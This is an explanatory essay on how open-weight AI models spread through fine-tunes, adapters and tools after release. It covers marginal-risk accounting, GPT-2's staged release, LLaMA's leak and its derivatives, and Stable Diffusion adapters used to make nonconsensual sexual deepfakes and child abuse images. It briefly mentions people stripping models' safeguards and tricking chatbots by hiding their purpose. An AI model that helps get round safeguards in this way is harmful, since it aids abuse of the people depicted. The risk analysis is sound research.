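# How fine-tunes, tools and know-how spread after an AI model is released

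## What a model release makes available, and how its added risk is measured

An open-weight AI model, such as one of Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them, and they determine how it responds to a given input. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). In the months after a model's weights are released, other people retrain it for new tasks, shrink it to run on cheaper machines, remove its safeguards and build products on it. The effects of a release therefore depend on this outside work as well as on the model the developer tested.

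### What a developer can publish

Besides a model's weights, a developer can publish its recipe, which consists of the training code, data, settings and methods. For current models, much of the recipe concerns post-training, meaning everything after the first large training run. This includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

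Outsiders who have only a model's weights can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it. If they have the training data and code, they can in principle train it again. If they have the recipe but not the weights, they can try to build something comparable, but they need computing power and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that written instructions do not fully convey.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, describes a scale from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are all free of restrictions. Many models loosely called "open source" fall in between. Meta's Llama releases, for instance, have a restrictive licence and include the code for running the model but not the code for training it.

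### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month and that the company has no way to take back.

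The developer can delete the model's files from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, but not from the machines of people who already have them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and casual users may never find another copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the old weights keep the old flaw. The operator of an API can see requests and close accounts, but a developer can't see the requests of someone who runs the weights on their own computer. That person can switch off any filter that came with the download. They can also try refusal removal, which means changing the model so that it no longer declines harmful requests.

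How much control a developer loses depends on the model. One too large for a desktop machine usually runs in a commercial data centre. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies hosting models for customers know which models they host, so a developer can ask them to watch for abuse. Control over closed models is also incomplete. Researchers have removed GPT-4's safeguards through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold.

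### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is anything people make from a released model. The most familiar way to make one is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own clinical notes so that it drafts notes in the hospital's style. An adapter, usually a type called LoRA, gets a similar result with a small file of extra weights that people can share separately and load on top of the original model. For example, an adapter might make an image generator draw like a particular illustrator.

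A merge combines the weights of several models, often without any new data. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of combining a coding model with a Japanese-language model to get one that codes in Japanese. A quantized copy holds the same weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

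Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A start-up might collect a large model's worked solutions to mathematics problems and train a small model to write solutions like them. Finally, people build surrounding tools, which don't change the model's weights. In May 2019 Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a web page that let anyone use OpenAI's language model GPT-2 without running any code. Users typed a sentence and the model continued it.

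Researchers who count derivatives mostly use a narrower definition than this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights. This excludes tools and any distilled model that started from fresh weights, however much it learned from its teacher.

Derivatives of a released model can have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One fairly small family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized copies. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes.

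### Published, private and undisclosed work

People who make a derivative may publish it, sell it, share it privately or keep it to themselves. Nearly all measurements cover only published derivatives, and they miss some of those. The map by Laufer and colleagues links a derivative to its parent model only where the uploader recorded the connection, and about a third of the models had no documentation page.

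Private sales leave less evidence. Kapoor and colleagues cite dark-web advertisements for tools that supposedly find software flaws automatically, and note that nobody could tell whether the tools were built on an open model. Sellers have little reason to name the model they use. Undisclosed work isn't advertised at all. A bank may fine-tune a model on confidential records inside its own network, and a criminal group or an intelligence service may do the same with other kinds of records. Keeping data in-house is one of the main reasons to use open weights, so secrecy by itself is poor evidence of bad intent.

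Both kinds go unmeasured for practical reasons. A private derivative has no public page to count, and it runs on hardware whose traffic the original developer never sees. Researchers can plant identifying marks in weights, or infer whether one model descends from another, but they need access to the suspect model, and a determined user can evade the tests. That leaves only indirect methods. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest watching for patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, checking derivatives on public sites, and sharing incident reports. They concede that these steps do not close the gap in measurement. A count of published derivatives is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to tell how much higher the true number is.

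A derivative can also move from one group to another. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four tiers, from ordinary people who never handle the weights to organisations with resources similar to the developer's, and argue that movement between tiers matters more than any tier alone. For example, removing safeguards is difficult, but if a professional team does it and publishes the result, people without that skill can download and run the modified model.

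### Marginal risk

Even without a released model, people would do some of the same harm with other tools. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm under the baseline, meaning the tools and information people would have had without it. Kapoor and colleagues built their paper around this idea because earlier studies had seemed to conflict when they were about different questions. For example, one group could show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another could show that the same information was already on the internet.

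Their framework has six steps. They worked it through for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits for testing break-ins.
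3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, scan their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The paper's authors knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this purpose.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Other researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
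6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not lose ground as models improved.

On that basis, in February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low, a conclusion that depended heavily on the sixth step. Using the same procedure, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, partly because users could fine-tune an image model to depict a specific person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though they note that this does not make those studies wrong.

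The framework's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. They also acknowledge that it does not help with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The measured risk also depends on the baseline. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted a stricter version of the test in its 2024 report on open weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. One objection to the last condition is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases add up. NTIA pointed out a different problem, which is that most research examines models that are already out, so the evidence that would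 have justified holding a model back may appear only after its release.

### Adding up the months

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but the definition becomes a sum as soon as time enters into it:

added harm = (h₁ − b₁) + (h₂ − b₂) + … + (h_T − b_T)

Here h₁ is the expected harm in the first month with the release, b₁ is the expected harm in the same month without it, and so on. T is the last month before an equivalent tool would have existed anyway.

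An invented example shows how much derivatives can add to a release's harm. Suppose the baseline is 10 units of harm a month, where a unit might be a million dollars lost to fraud. The release raises harm to 12 units a month for two months. Then derivatives appear, perhaps a fine-tune that writes better scam messages and a tool that sends them, and harm rises to 15 units a month for four months. After that, a substitute arrives that would have come even without the release, so the release no longer adds any harm.

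| Months | Baseline, per month | Release alone, per month | Release with derivatives, per month | Added harm, derivatives ignored | Added harm, derivatives counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 3–6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 12 | 24 |

An assessor who tested only the model as released, and got every figure right, would still have reported half the harm.

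The total depends just as much on when the substitute arrives. If it had arrived after two months, the total would have been 4 and the derivatives would have made no difference. If it had matched only the original model and needed two months to acquire derivatives of its own, the gap would have narrowed to 3 units a month for those two months before closing, for a total of 30. Individual terms can be negative if defenders put a model to use faster than attackers do.

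A test on release day helps to estimate the 12, but it doesn't give any of these numbers directly. Estimating the 15 requires forecasting what strangers will build, some of which they will never disclose. Estimating T requires forecasting what other developers will publish. The capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one (lately under a year), is at best a rough guide for that forecast.

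### GPT-2 and its replicators

The argument took its modern form in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company cited the danger of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position only in May, to what it called a staged release, in which larger versions would follow in steps.

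| Date (2019) | Size of the version released, in weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that what people did with each version of GPT-2 would inform the decision about the next. OpenAI also gave outside partners early access to study misuse. One partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This was an early attempt to test what a model's derivatives could do, in addition to testing the model itself.

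A staged release works only as long as the withheld weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

GPT-2 could be replicated without a leak. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Later that month two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published their own version with the full 1.5 billion weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reused code from a similar model called Grover, but had to devise their own data cleaning because OpenAI had described its method only briefly. Their model still scored close to the original on most of the datasets they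 tried. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a replication but decided against it after talking with other researchers. Little is known about most of the other replication efforts, and OpenAI itself was largely unable to find out how far they had got.

OpenAI had the same trouble with misuse. Its staff watched public forums for early signs of private development and found people discussing abuse but no working code. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this did not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without a release.

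By then a substitute had been public for about three months, so by the calculation above the November release can have added little harm. But OpenAI's decision to withhold its weights had helped to change the baseline by bringing the substitute forward. The Brown students built their model because OpenAI was withholding its own, and they published it partly to show how easily others could do the same.

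## Llama, 2023: how a leaked model acquired thousands of descendants

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA (later written Llama), a language model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it under a noncommercial research licence and said it would decide on access case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks.

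On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread. A Meta spokesperson conceded in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

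CyberScoop expected spam and disinformation, and the programmer Simon Willison added romance scams and automated radicalization. Neither reported an actual case. CyberScoop also thought that fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill. This was reasonable at the time, because LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Anyone who wanted a useful chatbot needed example conversations, expensive hardware and some experience of training models. Over the next three months, people outside Meta made all of these easier to get.

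| Date (2023) | Project | What it added | Reported cost | Barrier lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp | Software for running LLaMA on a laptop | Free to users | Hardware |
| 13 March | Alpaca | Instruction following, with a published recipe | Under $600 | Data |
| March | Alpaca-LoRA | Similar training, in the form of an adapter | Hours on one consumer graphics card | Hardware and skill |
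| 30 March | Vicuna | Longer answers and back-and-forth conversation | About $300 for training | Data |
| May | QLoRA | Fine-tuning of the 65-billion-weight version on one processor | 24 hours on one professional graphics card | Hardware |

### From the leak to QLoRA

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a MacBook with its weights quantized to 4 bits. At that precision, the 13-billion-weight version took up just under 8 gigabytes. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes running the two smallest versions on a laptop within a day of the software's release. Models of GPT-3's class had usually needed several data-centre chips costing over $8,000 each. By 12 March, another developer had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, where each token (a word or piece of a word)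 took about ten seconds. The next day, a Pixel 6 phone produced one token every 26 seconds. Later that spring, an internal Google memo reported five tokens a second on a Pixel 6, about 130 times as fast.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style for under $500, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. In a small blind comparison, the five students who had helped build Alpaca preferred its answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also noted that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did.

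The Stanford team published the data and code at once. They thought revealing the recipe carried some risk, because it showed how easily others could do the same. But they considered the recipe so simple that publishing the data, code and weights as well would add little more. This marginal-risk argument holds for anyone capable of following the recipe. The files still saved other people effort, and Vicuna's developers built on Alpaca's training scripts.

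Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, then published Alpaca-LoRA, which did Alpaca's training with an adapter. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the result could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi. Alpaca's creators had asked Meta for guidance before releasing their fine-tuned weights, but an adapter contains none of the original weights, so its maker could post it without passing on Meta's files.

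OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. To train Vicuna, a group of university researchers called LMSYS instead collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted on a website called ShareGPT (*Vicuna*, 2023). LMSYS published the code and weights but not the conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's total score on 80 questions was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

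The larger versions of LLaMA were still too big for most people to fine-tune. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, put the memory needed for the 65-billion-weight version at more than 780 gigabytes, which works out at 12 bytes per weight. Besides the weight itself, the computer has to hold the correction it is about to make and a running record of earlier corrections. QLoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone:

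1. It stores the original weights at 4 bits each, or half a byte, and freezes them. For 65 billion weights that comes to about 33 gigabytes.
2. It adds a small adapter to every layer of the model. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a grid of weights W. With the adapter, the output becomes XW + sXL₁L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow grids of new weights and s is a fixed scaling number.
3. During training it temporarily restores W to 16 bits for each calculation, but corrects only L₁ and L₂.

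The saving comes from the shape of the new grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If L₁ is 4,096 by 16 and L₂ is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The total memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA fell below 48 gigabytes, and Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance compared with ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. They also found that 9,000 good examples produced a better chatbot than a set of 450,000, so data became less of an obstacle too.

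QLoRA's developers built it into Hugging Face's standard software, and it has outlasted the models they tested it on. *What Broke & Why*, a guide to reinforcement learning published in November 2026, describes using QLoRA with a 30-billion-weight model from the Chinese Qwen series. The model's frozen weights then take up about 18 gigabytes.

It is hard to say how much of this work depended on the leak. Alpaca, Vicuna and QLoRA came from universities, whose researchers could apply to Meta for access. The leak made more difference to hobbyists and to people who wanted to use derivatives, since an adapter is useless without the base model. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for general use. If Meta would have done so anyway, the leak brought open access forward by a little over four months.

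### The "no moat" memo

In April 2023 a memo titled "We have no moat" circulated inside Google. A moat here means an advantage that competitors would find hard to overcome. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things "with $100 and 13B params that we struggle with at $10M and 540B". He argued that cheap fine-tunes could build on one another, so a small model that many people kept improving would overtake a large one that its owner rarely retrained. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. He thought the clear winner was Meta, because so many people were improving its model for free. The memo's timeline has errors,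 dating llama.cpp eight days too late and Vicuna eleven days too early.

Much of the evidence that open models had nearly caught up came from ratings of chatbot answers. For example, users liked the answers of Koala, a LLaMA fine-tune from Berkeley, at least as much as ChatGPT's in more than half of comparisons. Koala's developers soon showed why such ratings were misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations. About 70 paid raters, who did not know which model was which, judged around 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

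The clearest example is Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the broad mix. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After the most training, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself did on a second try. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two methods in reinforcement learning, the best imitation model gave a neat, confident list that was completely wrong. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

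Narrow training worked better. Training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. This matters for assessing risk because many kinds of misuse require only one task, and cheap imitation can produce a model that is good at a single task even if it may not produce a good all-round one. Gudibande and colleagues tried only simple ways of collecting data and training on it, and said that better methods might do more. The section on DeepSeek-R1 returns to that possibility.

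Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, which counts against Sernau's view that fine-tunes would make up for a small base. Later download figures also count against that view, but only for the minority of users who moved to very large models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the study of Hugging Face downloads, puts the average size of a downloaded model at 827 million weights in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most downloads were still of small models.

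Meta did not keep its clear lead. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's and Qwen's took 14% of downloads, and Meta was not among the ten most downloaded developers. A compressed copy of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models, so Meta still had some influence through other people's uploads.

Sernau was right about how cheap adaptation would become and how widely people would use it. In a sample of popular models, adapters and similar methods accounted for 0.7% of downloads up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025. Google also followed one of the memo's suggestions by releasing small open-weight models, the Gemma series. But closed models kept a short lead, which their developers can keep only by training better base models.

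### Family trees

LLaMA's first derivatives appeared one at a time, and a reader of technology blogs could follow them, but by 2025 there were far too many to follow that way. Laufer and colleagues produced family trees by linking models on Hugging Face to their recorded parents.

The Granite 3.1 tree from the previous section shows why the number of direct derivatives can mislead. Only 18 of its 146 derivatives, about 12%, were made directly from IBM's model. All the rest descend from two of those 18, one of which produced far more than the other. Anyone tracking the spread of a particular flaw or skill would have needed to watch the more prolific one at least as closely as IBM's release. In many other families, most derivatives were made directly from the original, but a few chains run to nearly 40 generations.

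Laufer and colleagues also compared models' labels, which record things such as licence, language and task. Across Hugging Face as a whole, models fine-tuned from the same parent had labels more similar to each other's than to their parent's. If fine-tuning changed labels at random, the opposite should be true, so the finding suggests that people who adapt the same model tend to change it in similar ways. The labels are uploaders' descriptions, so they don't show that the models behave alike.

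The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, with few derivatives at first, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off. In its first weeks, a family that will reach 200 models can look much like one that will reach 20,000, so early counts are hard to interpret. After a curve levels off, few new derivatives appear, but the existing ones can stay in use for years.

### Licences and documentation

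Some developers try to control derivatives through their licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms, and it forbids uses such as generating pornography. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs of models to see how well such terms survive. In 15% of pairs the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a looser one. Models derived from Gemma most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences that contain no such restrictions.

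The 20 most common licences can be arranged in a single order, roughly from restrictive to permissive, that matches the main direction of change in 132 of 140 pairs of licences. Five of the 20 are Llama licences, a sign of how many descendants Meta's later models have.

An uploader who swaps a restrictive licence for a permissive one may be breaking the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than the fear of being sued. The next person to download the model may see only the new licence and not know that restrictions ever applied. Still, 85% of derivatives kept their parent's licence, so people who check a derivative's licence will usually see its parent's terms.

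A derivative's documentation page is also about half as long as its parent's on average, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter, and about 30% of derivatives have pages labeled as automatically generated. Derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English. Someone who uses a model several generations down may therefore have little information about how it was trained or what it was tested for.

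### Which models people use

The model with the most direct derivatives in the 2025 map was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. However, the number of derivatives is a poor measure of use, because most uploads get very few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Half of those downloads went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site. About a million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of the total.

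Before late 2022, the top 100 developers received over 90% of model downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone received 40–60%. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists began publishing adapters, and the large companies' share shrank. In 2025 downloads started to concentrate again, this time around Chinese developers.

A good deal of this traffic now passes through groups that repackage other developers' models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, specialise in converting models to formats that run efficiently on ordinary machines. They accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If a developer found a serious flaw and published corrected weights, many users would get the correction only if groups like these repackaged it.

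Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Some come from software that automatically fetches a model for routine tests, so the study's main analysis counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation. One download can also supply a product with millions of users, who don't appear in the figures.

The family trees omit derivatives whose uploaders named no parent, and they place different sizes of the same model in separate families. The download history leaves out models that people later deleted or made private, in some cases perhaps because the models were harmful. Unpublished fine-tunes are missing too. Dettmers and colleagues, for example, trained more than 1,000 models for their QLoRA study and listed 32 in the collection they released. The leaked LLaMA files spread largely through torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers, so Hugging Face's figures don't show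 how many people obtained them.

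## Stable Diffusion and its successors: fine-tunes that make sexual deepfakes

In August 2022, six months before LLaMA leaked, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Some users soon fine-tuned it to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. Many of these were sexual and made without the person's consent. This is the best-documented harm from derivatives of open models, because researchers can count the fine-tunes that depict named people, and a British charity, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), has legal permission to search for sexual images of children.

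Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images. Software added random noise to each image, and the model learned to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's words. It learned what bodies, clothes and lighting generally look like, but its training images included few or no pictures of most private individuals. A sexual deepfake requires a model that can both draw nudity and reproduce a particular person's likeness, and derivatives can supply either ability.

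### From skilled work to a paid service

People faked nude photographs in Photoshop long before 2022, but each picture took time and skill. Closed image generators automated image-making, but their developers filtered the results. Anyone who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer could generate images without a filter.

In August 2022, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on a handful of photographs of one subject, such as a pet. Outsiders soon adapted it to Stable Diffusion, which could then depict people who had never appeared in its training data. But each fine-tuned version was a full copy of the model, several gigabytes in size, and making one required a powerful graphics card.

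LoRA adapters reduced both the computing needed to fine-tune a model and the size of the resulting file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some creators had needed only a couple of dozen photographs of a person, and that tutorials described the training as taking minutes on a consumer computer.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022, and the first model with the tag "Celebrity" appeared there the same month. Someone who wanted deepfakes of a well-known woman no longer had to train a model, but still had to install image software and learn to use it.

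"Nudify" services removed that work too. These apps and websites turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image, often for a fee, and customers can use them without special hardware and without knowing which model is running. Many users are children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and 11 boys had made or circulated the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The harm extends to girls who have not been depicted. The Children's Commissioner for England has found that some girls now post less online to protect themselves.

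### Counting the variants

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found that uploaders almost always used the tag for photorealistic images of identifiable people. The 34,439 tagged models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% of the models were LoRA adapters.

They then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion" in their names, or "Flux", a model family Black Forest Labs first released in August 2024. After dropping little-used models, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to decide which depicted real people.

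| Model family | Deepfake variants on Hugging Face | Deepfake variants on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

About 96% of these variants depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the subjects had consented. Of Civitai's 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 were of people who worked in film and television, 25 of musicians and 14 of adult film performers. But more than 1,000 of the site's "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

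The 100 most popular deepfake models received about 10% of the downloads, so use was far less concentrated than on Hugging Face as a whole. Demand is spread over thousands of subjects, so a host that removed only the most popular models would leave most downloads unaffected. Supply is more concentrated. One of the 2,804 accounts uploaded 975 models, while about half uploaded just one. Money explains little of this activity, since tips on Civitai for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

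The study does not show how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on what uploaders wrote about their models. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Some users presumably wanted harmless pictures of film stars. But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The count also leaves out private adapters, as other counts of derivatives do.

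Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux, which produced better images and was cheap to adapt. In December, 44% of the Flux adapters they examined depicted real people. The timing fits their explanation, but the table is weak evidence that people misused Flux more than Stable Diffusion. The name search found only 799 Stable Diffusion deepfakes on a site with more than 34,000 "Celebrity" models, so it probably missed most of the older ones.

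### Images of children

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. It then rose again, with analysts finding 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

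The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that some of this variation arises because the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which may help explain the rise in videos. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or embedded data indicates this, so they may be counting some of the most realistic fakes as photographs.

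Children's own reports are also increasing. Under-18s in Britain can use the Report Remove service to ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The suspected fakes include ordinary photo edits as well as AI images.

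The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run offline, accept any request and no operator monitors their use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) agree in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues make the same claim, but their sources include the IWF and Hawkins and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation. The IWF bases its statement largely on what analysts see in offenders' forums, and its report does not break down the 8,029 items by the tool that produced them.

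The adapters are stronger evidence. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. The charity had earlier reported an offender who shared models of 128 victims. One woman, now in her twenties, suffered sexual abuse between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained adapters on images of that abuse and given them away, so strangers can keep making new images of her. In such cases there is little doubt that a derivative contributed to the harm, since its maker built it to depict that victim.

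### How much of the harm comes from open derivatives?

Offenders' forums reveal little about other people who make sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 The Guardian reported on a study, also cited by the IWF, that estimated Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok is a closed AI product from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its users did not have to download a model or find an adapter.

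That is about 270,000 images a day. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai averaged around 19,000 downloads a day up to December 2024. If people had made 14 sexual images with each download, the daily totals would have been about equal. But one person may make thousands of images with a model and another none, so we can't tell from these figures which source was larger. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "nude". Still, the episode shows that a hosted product with weak safeguards can produce huge numbers of sexual images within days, because the company supplies both the computers and the users.

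The evidence linking Grok to criminal images of children is much weaker. IWF analysts saw an offender post 16 images and say they came from Grok Imagine, Grok's image tool. Three met the criminal threshold in Britain, but the analysts could not verify where they came from. People on these forums mostly advised against using Grok because xAI might be able to identify users, and some forums banned anyone who tried.

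Nudify services make attribution even harder. Customers see a hosted product, but the operator may be running an open model with someone else's fine-tune without disclosing it. Closed products can also contribute to the misuse of open models. The IWF found that some offenders got technical help with open image models from ordinary chatbots by hiding their purpose.

Nobody can calculate from this evidence how much of the harm is due to open derivatives, but the share probably differs between groups of users. Offenders who want anonymity, or images of a particular victim, have few good hosted alternatives, so open models and adapters probably add a lot to the risk from this group. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate will use whatever app is easiest to find. Removing open adapters would prevent that only if the available apps depended on them.

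Adapters may also become less important. The IWF reports that some newer models can reproduce a child's likeness from a single picture without further training. If that becomes normal, more responsibility will shift from the people who make derivatives to the developers of the original models.

### Cleaning the training data

One response is to remove sexual images from the training data, so that the original model cannot draw nudity well. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. But version 1.5 was still available, and more than two years later Hawkins and colleagues found that people were downloading it over 3 million times a month.

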